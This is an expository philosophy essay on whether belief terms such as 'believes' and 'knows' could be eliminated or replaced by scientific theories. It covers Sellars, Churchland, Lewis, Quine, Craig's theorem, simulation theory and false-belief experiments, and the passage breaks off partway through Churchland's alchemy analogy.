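# Can "believes" and "knows" be replaced by tested theories of mind and behaviour?

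## Belief terms, and what dispensing with them could mean

Belief terms, such as "believes", "knows", "wants", "hopes" and "suspects", are the words people use to describe minds when they explain or predict behaviour. People apply them to each other, to animals and increasingly to machines. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether these words name anything inside the head, and about whether a finished science of behaviour would have any use for them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Eliminative Materialism*, William Ramsey traces the modern dispute to the mid-twentieth century. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars proposed that people may inherit their picture of the mind from their culture, as a primitive theory, rather than read it directly off their own inner life. Sellars thought the theory was correct, but theories can be false, and others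 soon took up that possibility.

The ordinary explanation "she took the umbrella because she believed it would rain" names an act (taking the umbrella), an attitude (believing) and the content of that attitude (that it would rain). It also depends on an unstated want, presumably to stay dry, which the speaker can omit because any listener will fill it in. Without that want the explanation fails, since someone who loved getting soaked could have held the same belief and left the umbrella behind.

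A propositional attitude is a mental state, such as believing, knowing or wanting, that people describe with a verb and a that-clause ("believes that it is raining"). The verb gives the attitude and the that-clause gives the content. The two vary independently, so a farmer can hope that it will rain while a bride fears that it will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts the attitudes by what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a belief that it will rain is false if the rain never comes. The world is supposed to fit a desire, so if the rain never comes, the farmer's desire is unsatisfied rather than false.

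Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour by their attitudes. Much of it rests on the rarely stated rule that someone who wants X, and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X, will tend to do Y, other things being equal. The qualification allows for many exceptions. A man who wants to lose weight may still eat ice cream because he wants the ice cream more. Even so, the rule lets us make definite predictions from very little information. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, we can predict without examining Jay's brain that Jay will probably stay at home.

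Philosophers also disagree about whether the word "because" is causal here. Those influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe held that her belief makes sense of her taking the umbrella without causing it. Since Donald Davidson, most philosophers of action have held that a reason of this sort is also a cause.

### How belief terms differ from the terms of physics

Beliefs and desires can be about things that are absent or do not exist. A child can want a unicorn for her birthday and believe that it would be happy in the garage. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality, a term that has no special connection with intending to do something. Theories of content try to explain how a physical state could have this property, which is hard to see because ordinary physical relations need both things to exist. A magnet, for example, cannot attract a nonexistent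 nail.

Beliefs can also be mistaken. Even if the day stayed dry, the belief that it would rain explains why someone took an umbrella just as well as a true belief would have. Nothing in astronomy corresponds to this, since only the astronomer can be mistaken when a planet strays from its predicted path.

The third peculiarity is that swapping one name for another can make a true belief report false, even when both names refer to the same thing. Ann can tell anyone who asks that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, but she has never come across the name Samuel Clemens. Twain and Clemens were the same man, so if Mark Twain grew up in Missouri, then Samuel Clemens grew up in Missouri. Yet "Ann believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" is true, while "Ann believes that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" is, on the usual reading, false. The difference affects what Ann does. She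 will cross town for a lecture on Mark Twain but walk past a poster for a lecture on Samuel Clemens. So an explanation by belief depends on how a person thinks of a thing as well as on which thing it is. By contrast, a force acting on the Evening Star acts on Venus, whichever name we use.

"Knows" is stricter than "believes" because it requires truth. If the day stayed dry, "she knew it would rain" is false, whatever was going on in her head, while "she believed it would rain" can still be true. Saying that she knew is therefore partly a claim about the weather. Two people could be in the same internal state and yet only one of them know that it would rain, because it rained only in her town. Knowledge is at least true belief, and most philosophers also require something more, such as good grounds.

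### Four ways of doing without a term

The claim that science could dispense with words like "believes" and "knows" is ambiguous, and much of the early argument suffered from this. The claim could be about whether the words refer to anything in the world, whether science keeps using them, or both.

| Model case | Does anything answer to the term? | Does science keep the term? |
|---|---|---|
| Demons | No | No |
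| Light | Yes, electromagnetic radiation | Yes, though another vocabulary could do its work |
| Weeds | Yes, a mixed lot of plants | No |
| Mass points | No | Yes, as an aid to calculation |

People once explained fits and wild outbursts by demonic possession. Modern medicine explains the same behaviour by schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome and other disorders. Nothing in those accounts is enough like a malevolent spirit to be called a demon, so people concluded that demons had never existed. By contrast, when physicists came to identify light with electromagnetic radiation, they gave up much of what their predecessors had thought about it but still held that light exists. The philosopher Steven Savitt named these two kinds of theory change in the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still uses his terms. A change is ontologically radical if the old theory's objects are no longer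 thought to exist, and ontologically conservative if they have a place in the new theory, usually with corrections.

The radical outcome for belief, as the philosopher William Lycan spells it out, is that no creature has ever had a belief, desire, intention, hope or wish. Paul Churchland, whose 1981 article shaped the modern debate, argued for this claim on the ground that folk psychology is a bad theory. But the claim doesn't depend on folk psychology being a theory at all (the view called theory-theory). As Ramsey points out in the Stanford entry, it needs only the premises that the concept of belief sets some requirements and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. We can deny that cherubs exist, for example, even though they presumably never belonged to any explanatory theory.

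Some philosophers have sought a position between the two outcomes. Rorty (1965) defended what he called a disappearance form of the theory that sensations are brain processes. On this view, what people call sensations are nothing but brain processes, but there are no sensations, just as there are no demons. Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, argued that nobody can hold both claims. They began by asking why we keep tables and temperature after physics has explained them, but reject demons and caloric fluid (the substance people once took heat to be). Rorty had answered that dropping the word "table" would be monstrously inconvenient, while dropping "demon" is no inconvenience. But he also conceded that dropping "sensation" would be extremely impractical, so by the test of convenience, sensations should be kept, as tables are.

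They then set out a dilemma. Either being a sensation rules out being a brain process or it does not. If it does, and everything mental is physical, then there are no sensations, and everyone who has ever reported a pain said something false, which Rorty did not want to accept. If it does not, then the English word "sensation" denotes certain brain processes, and since brain processes exist, the sentence "there are sensations" is true. The position in between therefore turns out to be either plain elimination or reduction.

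Lycan and Pappas were writing about sensations, and eliminativists made propositional attitudes their main focus only in the 1980s. I think the dilemma would carry over to belief, except that the disputed requirement is more likely to be that the state is a distinct inner cause with its own content than that it is non-physical.

There is no agreed measure of how far a thing may differ from its old description before we should conclude that it never existed. Stephen Stich, once a leading critic of belief, came to think that there is often no clear answer to whether a thing never existed or was only misdescribed, because no theory of reference draws the line in a principled way. Ramsey replies that people need no theory of reference to agree that "black bile" names nothing. That is right about clear cases, but belief may not be one of them. A single change of theory can also keep some terms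 and drop others. When scientists came to explain heat as molecular motion, they kept temperature and dropped caloric fluid. A revolution in psychology could likewise keep wants and drop beliefs.

Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category, because it depends on what gardeners dislike and doesn't match the natural groupings of plants. Several philosophers have made the same complaint about psychological categories. Paul Griffiths argues that "emotion" covers automatic responses such as fear, more reflective states such as jealousy, and social constructions, and that different mechanisms almost certainly produce them. Edouard Machery argues that "concept" covers several kinds of stored information, and that psychologists would do better to name each kind separately.

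Philosophers often call these proposals eliminativism. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objects to the label because one can drop a category for grouping things badly and still accept that its members exist. He calls this kind dissolution. He also finds it ironic that philosophers who warn against putting unlike things under one label have done so with their own view. But kind dissolution needs a standard for good scientific categories, and the proposed standards are contentious. If grouping unlike things were enough to disqualify a category, psychology would have to give up memory and inference as well.

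Finally, scientists keep some terms without supposing that those terms refer to anything. A mass point, for example, has mass but no size. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, observed that nobody has made sense of where a given mass point is, or of when there are two mass points rather than one. Physicists still use mass points because they simplify the calculations and the answers are close enough. Someone could likewise keep predicting that people will carry umbrellas when they "believe" it will rain, without supposing that the word names a state inside them. This is the reverse of kind dissolution, which grants that the things exist but drops the word.

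### Quine's doubt

Quine also thought that the line between eliminating a thing and explaining it was much less important than it looks. His model was the ordered pair in mathematics, an object ⟨x, y⟩ that keeps track of which item comes first. Mathematicians require only that if ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨z, w⟩, then x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski met this requirement by defining ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. On this definition ⟨1, 2⟩ is {{1}, {1, 2}} and ⟨2, 1⟩ is {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets, so the order is preserved. Norbert Wiener had earlier used another set, {{x}, {y, ∅}}, where ∅ is the set with no members. The two definitions conflict, but Quine counted both as right because they differ only on points that nobody cares about. He saw no real difference between saying that Kuratowski told us what ordered pairs are and saying that he showed us how to manage without them. Quine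 summed this up as "explication is elimination", where explication means replacing a troublesome expression with a clearer one that does the same job.

Quine then applied this to the mind. If physiologists can supply a bodily state wherever people now speak of pain or anger, we can say either that pain has turned out to be a bodily state or that bodily states have replaced pain. He compared this to the molecular theory of matter, which can be described either as explaining solid objects or as replacing them with swarms of molecules. If Quine is right, discarding belief, as we did demons, would not be fundamentally different from explaining it, as we did light.

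Quine himself narrowed this conclusion, however, by adding that elimination counts as explication only if the replacement functions enough like the original. Raab (2021), in *Quine on Explication*, argues that Quine's procedure removes the troublesome expression, but that the new theory must still contain objects to do the old work. Light passes this test and demons fail it, since no part of psychiatry does what a demon was supposed to do. The two cases therefore differ in how much of the old role the successor fills.

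Quine's examples were also easy. "Jones is angry" needs only some bodily state to stand in for anger, whereas "Ann believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" needs a state with a content. That content could have been false, and it changes if "Samuel Clemens" replaces "Mark Twain". In a footnote, Quine pointed to work that separates the issue of intentionality from his argument about mind and body. He also described a full reduction of mental states to physiology as a separate and far more ambitious programme.

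*Method Before Ontology* (Tümkaya, 2026) defends Quine and Rorty against the charge that they confused elimination with reduction. Tümkaya argues that they understood the distinction but denied that it mattered. On this reading, eliminativism's founders saw it chiefly as a method for revising or retiring psychological terms under pressure from science, and questions about what exists came later. Tümkaya adds that hardly anyone would count as an eliminativist on Ramsey's definition. This may well be correct as history, but whether beliefs exist still matters, whichever view is called eliminativism. A jury can correctly find that the defendant believed the gun was loaded if beliefs are like weeds, which exist even though botany has no use for the category, but every such finding is false if beliefs are like demons, which don't exist.

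Three positions divide the field:

- Eliminativism holds that folk psychology is so wrong that nothing in the world answers to "belief".
- Realism about attitudes holds that beliefs are real inner states that cause behaviour through their content.
- Instrumentalism holds that belief terms earn their place by the predictions they give, and not by naming inner parts.

Kind dissolution does not fit neatly into any of the three. Someone who thinks that "belief" covers several quite different inner states can agree with the realist that the states exist and with the eliminativist that psychology should stop using the word.

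## Belief as a term in a theory

Eliminativists and many realists agree that folk psychology is a theory and that "belief" gets its meaning from its place in that theory, much as "electron" does from its place in physics. They disagree about whether the theory is true. Their shared premise, called theory-theory, can look odd at first because we seem simply to have thoughts and to know that we have them, without theorising about them.

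### Sellars's story

Sellars answered this worry in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) by imagining prehistoric ancestors whose language covers only public things, such as rocks, rivers, what people do, and what they would do in other circumstances. He called the language Rylean, after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had tried to explain talk about the mind as talk about behaviour and tendencies to behave. These ancestors can also discuss one another's speech, for example by saying that an utterance is false or that it means the river is high, but they have no word for a thought.

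A man named Jones then notices that people act intelligently when they are silent as well as when they reason aloud. One hungry man announces that there is food in front of him and eats it, while another eats without a word. Jones proposes that, given their hunger, both men eat because of an inner episode modelled on the spoken sentence. He calls such episodes thoughts, and says that speaking aloud is only the last stage of a process that begins with them. Like any scientist who works from a model, he has to explain where the likeness stops, so he adds that no hidden tongue moves and nothing makes a sound. But he holds that thoughts are about things, as utterances are. In his theory thoughts cause speech, yet we understand what it is for a thought to be about something by starting from the meaning of speech.

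Jones has no view about brains. Sellars holds that thoughts are "in" people roughly as molecules are "in" a gas, and that later scientists may or may not identify thoughts with events in the cortex.

Finally, Jones teaches people to describe their own thoughts. Tom concludes from Dick's behaviour that Dick is thinking that it will rain. Dick can draw the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence. Jones applauds when Dick's self-descriptions fit the evidence and frowns when they don't, and in time Dick gives fairly reliable reports without observing his own behaviour. So we could report our thoughts easily even if the words for them began as terms in a theory.

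Because of this reporting use, Sellars thought it "most misleading" to call the concepts of thinking theoretical without qualification. His story is also about passing thoughts, whereas a belief can last for years and through sleep. Later theory-theorists have been less cautious and extend the account to beliefs and desires generally.

### Churchland's parallel

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued for the same premise from the way people explain behaviour. He held that explaining an event requires at least a rough law connecting it with whatever explains it. Since ordinary people explain one another's behaviour all the time and do it well, he concluded that they must share many such laws, even if they could not list them.

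He also argued that these laws have the same form as the laws of physics. The phrase "has a mass of n" has a gap for a number, and filling the gap gives a property that an object can have. "Believes that p" works the same way, with a gap for a proposition.

| | Physics | Folk psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Law | For any x, m and f: if x has a mass of m and a net force of f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m | For any x, p and q: if x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion, distraction and so on, x believes that q |
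| Instance | A net force of 10 newtons acts on a 2-kilogram trolley, so it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared | Maria believes that it is Monday, and that if it is Monday the museum is shut, so she believes that the museum is shut |
| Relation the law relies on | Division, which holds between numbers | Entailment, which holds between propositions |

Folk psychologists use relations between propositions to describe how people think, much as physicists use relations between numbers to describe how objects behave. Churchland concluded that the intentionality of mental states is a structural feature of the concepts of folk psychology, with a close counterpart in physics, rather than a mystery of nature.

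The parallel is good but less perfect than Churchland claimed. In the physical law, we can swap one name for a number with any other name for the same number, so a trolley with a mass of two kilograms also has a mass equal, in kilograms, to the only even prime. Names inside a belief report can't always be swapped this way, as the case of Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens showed. Churchland could reply that the two names yield two different propositions, but he would then have to explain when propositions differ, and nobody needs such an explanation for numbers. The folk-psychological law can also be read as a standard of good reasoning. If Maria fails to conclude that the museum is shut, we may say that she has made a mistake, but a trolley cannot make a mistake in how it accelerates.

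Theory-theory has an advantage in explaining how anyone can know that other people have minds. We can't deduce this from their behaviour, and generalising from our own case alone is a weak argument. For Churchland, the belief that other people have mental states is an ordinary explanatory hypothesis, and we should accept it to the extent that it explains and predicts what they do better than its rivals. A Martian with a very different psychology could reach the same conclusion about us. But if introspection is a trained habit of describing ourselves in the terms of a theory, our certainty that we have beliefs is only as good as the theory. Churchland compared it to the certainty people once had that they could see the starry sphere turning overhead.

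### How a theory can define its own terms

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, used a detective story to explain how a theory could have given "belief" a meaning even if nobody ever defined the word. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. No one has heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, but by the end everyone understands them, because they name whoever did those things. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to be the only three people who fit, the audience must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

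Lewis proposed treating the platitudes of folk psychology as the detective's story and the names of mental states as its unexplained names. He had set out the general method two years earlier, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). Three platitudes are enough to show how it works:

- **Sight:** someone who has a thing in plain view tends to believe that it is there.
- **Thirst:** someone who has gone a day without water tends to desire that she drinks.
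- **Action:** someone who desires that q, and believes that doing A would bring it about that q, tends to do A.

Join the three into one long sentence and write it as T[belief, desire]. Everything in it except "belief" and "desire" belongs to vocabulary that we already understand. Now replace those two words with variables and say that something fits them:

∃B ∃D T[B, D]

In words, there are two states, B and D, such that someone who has a thing in plain view tends to be in state B towards the proposition that it is there, someone who has gone a day without water tends to be in state D towards the proposition that she drinks, and someone in D towards q and in B towards the proposition that doing A would bring about q tends to do A. Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the William Ramsey of the Stanford entry). Lewis's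 definition then reads:

⟨belief, desire⟩ = the one pair ⟨B, D⟩ such that T[B, D]

The definition is not circular, because no mental word appears on its right-hand side. Philosophers who tried to define belief by behaviour alone ran into a problem, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what she wants, as in the umbrella example. Lewis avoids this problem by defining belief and desire together.

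Suppose physiologists find that two neural states, N₁ and N₂, are the only pair that satisfies T. It follows logically that belief is N₁ and desire is N₂, just as it followed that X was Plum. Lewis argued that the definition and the discovery together entail such identifications, whereas many philosophers had thought that scientists make them as an extra step, for simplicity. He allowed that different neural states might fill the roles in different species, or even in different people.

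"Belief" fails to refer if nothing comes close to filling the roles, or if two candidates fit equally well. Our three platitudes would probably fail because too many candidates fit. Suspecting that the tap works, for instance, may get a thirsty person to turn it just as believing does, so B could be either state. A usable definition needs many more platitudes, and it has to work even if some of them are false. If the detective gives the time of one event as 11:17 when it was 11:37, his story is true of nobody, yet "Y" still names Peacock. For this reason Lewis required only that most of the platitudes hold, which with our three would mean any two. He didn't specify how close a candidate must come to filling the roles, and thought the idea of coming close was easier to understand than to analyse.

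On this account, mental terms also succeed or fail as a group, because each is defined partly by its relations to the others. That makes it harder to see how psychologists could keep desire while dropping belief. They would have to show that a smaller set of platitudes, with those about belief removed, still picks out desire.

Lewis didn't think anyone had introduced mental terms in this way. He called the history a myth, and a good one if our words mean what they would have meant had it been true. He admitted that he had not tested this hypothesis, but offered as evidence that the platitudes seem almost true by definition. Strictly, he argued, it is true by definition only that either mental states such as pain do not exist or most of our platitudes about them are true. A realist and an eliminativist can both accept the corresponding claim about belief. Lewis's test is hard for the eliminativist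 to meet, though, because it depends on how many platitudes are false, not on what they leave out. The fact that folk psychology doesn't cover sleep or mental illness, which is part of Churchland's case against it, would not by itself show that "belief" names nothing.

### Can logic remove the term?

Our Ramsey sentence doesn't contain the word "belief", but anyone who asserts it is still committed to two inner states that do what beliefs and desires do. Hempel (1958) pointed out in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* that a Ramsey sentence removes the names of hypothetical entities but still implies that such entities exist.

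Hempel was examining a more ambitious argument, which appealed to behaviourist psychologists. B. F. Skinner had described psychological theories as chains with three links: something observable happens to an animal, which produces an inner state, which produces observable behaviour. If each link determines the next, a law must connect the first and third directly, and we can leave out the second. The resulting dilemma is that science doesn't need theoretical terms whether or not they connect observations. If they do, we could connect the observations without them, and if they don't, they are useless.

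The obvious way to replace a word like "expects" is to define it in terms of behaviour. Edward Tolman and his colleagues tried this in 1946 for a rat's expectation of food at a place L. Roughly, a rat expects food at L if, when it is hungry and the path it was trained on is blocked, it runs down the path that points straight to L. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already found the flaw in such definitions. In standard logic, "if C then E" counts as true whenever C is false. A rat asleep in its cage is not undergoing the test, so by this definition it expects food at L and everywhere else. Carnap's remedy was to apply the definition only to rats that undergo the test. This avoids the absurd result but leaves open what the other rats expect, so "expects" can no longer be replaced everywhere.

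In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that all of a theory's theoretical terms can be eliminated at once. Ketland's *Craig's Theorem* states the result as "any recursively enumerable theory is recursively axiomatizable". In other words, if a machine can list a theory's theorems, then the theory has a set of axioms for which a machine can check whether any given sentence belongs to it. To eliminate the theoretical terms, we have a machine list all the theory's consequences that contain only observational words, which we call F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. The first axiom is F(0), the second is F(1) written twice with "and" in between, the third is F(2) written three times, and so on. The repetition adds nothing to what the sentences mean, but it lets us check whether a given sentence is an axiom by counting the repetitions, running the machine to that place in the list, and comparing.

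Suppose that everyone who hears a forecast of rain believes it will rain, and that everyone who believes this takes an umbrella. Then everyone who hears the forecast takes an umbrella. The purged theory keeps this consequence but doesn't mention belief. Any observation that counted against either it or the original theory would count against both.

Even so, removing the term "belief" isn't worth the added complexity. If there are five ways of learning that rain is coming and six things that people do about it, a theory that includes belief needs eleven laws, five linking the ways of learning to the belief and six linking the belief to the actions. Without belief, the theory needs thirty laws, one for each combination. Craig's own method adds even more, since it always produces infinitely many axioms, even where a short list would do.

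Hempel's more serious objection concerned inductive support. In his example, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. These statements give symptoms of white phosphorus, but no set of symptoms that proves a substance is white phosphorus, so no observational prediction follows from them by strict logic. Craig's method therefore yields a theory that contains only truths of logic. Yet a chemist who finds a substance with the first five symptoms will reasonably infer that it is white phosphorus and expect it to catch fire on a hot day.

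We use beliefs in the same way. If a neighbour brings in her washing, covers the woodpile and takes an umbrella, we infer that she believes it will rain and expect to find her skylight shut. This prediction depends on the belief being the best explanation of what we have seen. It does not follow logically from her actions, because people may do those three things for other reasons.

A behaviourist could answer that we might observe how often people who do those three things also shut their skylights, and make that correlation a law. But we would need new observations for every new combination of behaviour, whereas the idea of belief lets us make the prediction before anyone has checked. Anyone who wants a science without belief therefore cannot rely on Craig's theorem and has to build and test a rival theory.

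### Simulation instead of theory

All of this assumes that people understand one another by using a theory. Gordon notes that philosophers and psychologists had widely assumed this since the 1960s. He and Jane Heal independently challenged it in 1986, and Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, their alternative is that we represent other people's mental processes by generating similar processes in ourselves. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move can look at the board from his side, work out what she would do, and allow for his being a weaker player. She doesn't need laws about how chess players think, because she can use her own similar mind as a model.

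Among simulation theorists, Goldman holds that we must be able to ascribe mental states to ourselves before we can ascribe them to others by simulation, but Gordon does not require this.

If we predict other people by simulation, we should predict them correctly whenever we would react as they do. Critics have looked for cases where we would react the same way but predict wrongly. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that office workers who had chosen their own lottery tickets asked over four times as much for them as workers who had been handed theirs. People who hear the experiment described tend not to expect this, which suggests they are using a mistaken theory. Simulation theorists reply that a brief description gives the listener the wrong starting point for a simulation, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing Langer's result.

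The two sides also partly answer different questions. Lewis's account is about what "belief" means, and simulation theory is about how people arrive at their predictions. Someone could predict her friends' behaviour entirely by simulation and still use the word "belief" with a meaning that comes from the platitudes.

### The false-belief task

Much of the evidence comes from young children. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic experiment in 1983. Children heard about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a different cupboard. The experimenters asked where Maxi would look for it when he came back. To give the right answer, the first cupboard, a child has to consider what Maxi believes rather than where the chocolate is. None of the three-year-olds answered correctly every time, compared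 with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

Children passed later, simpler versions at a younger age. Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined 178 studies in 2001 and found that children went from mostly failing to mostly passing at a little over three and a half. Experiments that track where infants look may point to some earlier sensitivity to what other people know, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

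Theory-theorists explain this pattern as a change of theory. On their account, three-year-olds do not yet have the idea of a state that can misrepresent the world, and they acquire it in much the way that a scientist adopts a better hypothesis. Gordon thought that simulation explained the pattern better. He argued that a child without the right theory should be unable to predict what Maxi will do, and that a child with it should handle true and false beliefs equally well. Three-year-olds instead confidently predict that Maxi will go to where the chocolate really is, as we would expect if they put themselves in Maxi's place without setting aside what they know. But theory-theorists can also explain this confident mistake, by supposing that younger children have a simpler theory in which people act according to how things really are.

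Both sides also cite autism. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave three groups of children a similar task, about a marble that one doll moves while another is out of the room. The task was passed by 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children, although the autistic group had the highest average mental age. Gordon connected this result with autistic children often engaging in little pretend play, since simulating another person is, on his view, a kind of pretending. Leslie attributed both the difficulty with the task and the limited pretend play to an impairment in a specialised mechanism for representing mental states.

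A more informative test compares what children say about themselves with what they say about others. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988) showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, and asked what they had thought was in it before it was opened. Many three-year-olds answered "pencils". Wellman and his colleagues found that children were about as likely to be wrong about their own earlier false beliefs as about another person's. This is a difficulty for Goldman's view that knowledge of our own states comes first, though he can reply that recalling a belief one has given up is harder than reporting a present one. The result does not count against Gordon, who never claimed that self-knowledge comes first. The false-belief task shows fairly well when children begin to answer correctly about mistaken beliefs, but it has not shown whether they do so by theory or by simulation.

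### What elimination needs

Elimination requires only a shared concept of belief, as Ramsey pointed out. He adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even opponents of theory-theory usually grant that we have one. Simulation theory therefore doesn't undercut eliminativism, as some critics hoped it would on the grounds that simulation is a skill and a skill can't be false. A person who simulates her neighbour and concludes that he believes it will rain has still ascribed a belief to him. If nothing in him is anything like a belief, she is wrong, however she reached the conclusion. This reply has less force against someone who uses "believes" without attributing any particular sort of inner state, because that person claims less that could be false.

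Simulation would also weaken an argument realists often make, that our success in predicting one another is evidence that folk psychology is true. If we make these predictions by using our own minds as models, the success may show only that our minds are alike. A person can predict how a friend will react to bad news because she would react the same way, even if her theory of why they react that way is wrong.

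## The case for elimination

Churchland granted that ordinary people predict one another's behaviour remarkably well. He thought this success had kept philosophers from asking what folk psychology fails to explain, whether it has improved, and how it fits with the other sciences. He judged it so poor on all three counts that people would openly doubt it if it were less familiar.

### Three complaints

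Churchland began with what folk psychology doesn't explain. We spend a third of our lives asleep, and nothing we know about beliefs and desires explains why. Nor does it explain mental illness, differences in intelligence, creative imagination, perceptual illusions, or how a fielder runs to the spot where a ball will land. If someone asks where you spent last Christmas, you retrieve the answer at once from a lifetime of stored information, but a folk psychologist can say only that you remembered it.

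Learning seemed to Churchland an especially hard case for folk psychology, which treats it as gaining and revising beliefs. But a baby has to learn how to form and handle beliefs, and it can't learn that by handling beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor avoids this problem by supposing that thought has a language-like form from birth, a view Churchland rejected.

Churchland also objected to folk psychology's historical record. People once explained much of nature by attributing attitudes to it. They thought the wind could be angry and the river generous, and they made sacrifices to placate them. Over the last two or three thousand years, people have gradually restricted such explanations to human beings and the higher animals. Churchland thought that even now we explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did. He called folk psychology a degenerating research programme, the philosopher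 Imre Lakatos's term for theories that have stopped yielding new discoveries.

Folk psychology also stands apart from the rest of science, which Churchland thought was perhaps its worst failing. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of the human animal, though it is still very incomplete. Nothing in that account so far corresponds to believing that it will rain. Churchland compared folk psychology to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

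Churchland's conclusion was weaker than his reputation suggests. He opened his paper with the full eliminativist claim and predicted that neuroscience would displace folk psychology, but after setting out the three complaints, he concluded only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. Tümkaya reads him as betting on how future science will turn out. The Churchlands preferred the name "revisionary materialism", because nobody can know beforehand how much of the old vocabulary will survive.

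### Replies to the three complaints

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, answered each complaint. They saw no reason why a theory that explains people's actions should also explain sleep or how people catch balls. Scientists have often been wrong about which facts belong together. Early theorists of light, for example, tried to explain facts that really concern the eye and the brain, and their work suffered as a result. Eighteenth-century chemists expected one theory to explain both why metals shine and how they form compounds, and critics faulted Lavoisier's new chemistry for covering only the compounds. His theory was incomplete in much the same way as folk psychology, but it was still a great advance.

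They added that cognitive psychologists have built detailed theories of perception, memory and learning using states recognisably like beliefs and desires. How much this helps depends on how closely those states resemble beliefs and desires. For example, the visual system uses some state to work out depth from two flat images, but few people would call that state one of their beliefs.

Horgan and Woodward answered the charge of stagnation by arguing that folk psychology has changed. They conjectured that Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained conduct mainly by fixed character traits, whereas people now often point to the situation and more readily accept unconscious beliefs and motives. Their better argument was that most people use folk psychology to explain particular acts and have no interest in discovering new laws. A detective who concludes that a blow to the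 head killed the victim relies on knowledge that is thousands of years old, but its age does not weaken his conclusion.

Churchland could reply that old knowledge is suspect only when it has accumulated unsolved problems. Physiologists can explain why a blow to the head kills, so the detective's rule has support from science. Folk psychology has no such support if Churchland is right that it doesn't fit with the rest of science, so his charge of stagnation depends largely on that claim.

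Horgan and Woodward agreed with Churchland that nobody is likely to reduce folk psychology to neuroscience, but they denied that folk psychology must be false without such a reduction. A reduction would match each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state and derive the laws of folk psychology from those of neuroscience. They appealed to Davidson's view that every particular mental event is a brain event, even though no strict law connects mental kinds with neural kinds. Similarly, sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz watches are all physical objects, but no description in the language of physics fits all clocks and nothing else. Ann's belief that it will rain could be one sort of brain state and Tom's another, and each could still cause the person who has it to take an umbrella. Churchland had inferred that folk psychology is probably false from the claim that it probably can't be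 reduced, without considering this possibility.

This reply shows that folk psychology could be true without a reduction, but gives no evidence that it is true. A believer in demons could equally say that each case of possession is some brain event. Support for the existence of beliefs would come from evidence that some brain events arise from perception, combine with desires and lead to action in the way that folk psychology requires.

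### The record of other folk theories

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey also credits Churchland with an argument from past failures. Folk physics, folk biology and folk ideas about disease all turned out to be badly wrong. People used to think, for instance, that a moving object left to itself soon comes to rest, and that the heavens turn around us once a day. The mind is a far harder subject than any of these, so it would be surprising if our ancestors got it right at the first attempt.

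The record of folk theories is less one-sided than this suggests. Horgan and Woodward point out that people have long known that a rock can shatter a pot, that a camel will die without water and that heat makes water boil. We tend not to call such knowledge a folk theory, because we still accept it.

Even where folk theories failed, the things they described often turned out to exist. Physicists found that an object's weight depends on the pull of the planet it is on as well as on the object itself, but they didn't conclude that nothing has weight. Astronomers stopped believing in the turning sphere of the heavens, but not in the stars that people had placed on it. The record of folk theories therefore makes it likely that much of what we say about belief is wrong. It is weaker evidence that there are no beliefs, since on Lewis's account "belief" can still refer to something even if a fair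 number of the platitudes about it are false.

### The alchemist's defence

Many philosophers thought that functionalism protected belief from being replaced by neuroscience. Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of. Creatures with very different brains could then share beliefs, so a theory of one kind of brain could not replace a psychology that covers them all. Churchland replied with a story about alchemy.

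In one version of alchemy, four spirits called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac gave substances their properties. Mercury, for example, made metals shine and melt. Alchemists had some success working with materials, but Churchland credited this more to the craft they learned as apprentices than to their theory. The chemistry of Lavoisier and Dalton later replaced the spirits altogether.

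Churchland imagined a clever alchemist who tries to stop the new chemistry from replacing alchemy. The alchemist argues that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state. A thing is in that state if it tends to reflect light, to melt when heated and to unite with other things in the same state. Many different materials could fit this description, so the alchemist concludes that the new chemists, who study only what things are made of, can't replace it. He can even claim to make gold, since on his view anything that behaves enough like gold counts as gold.

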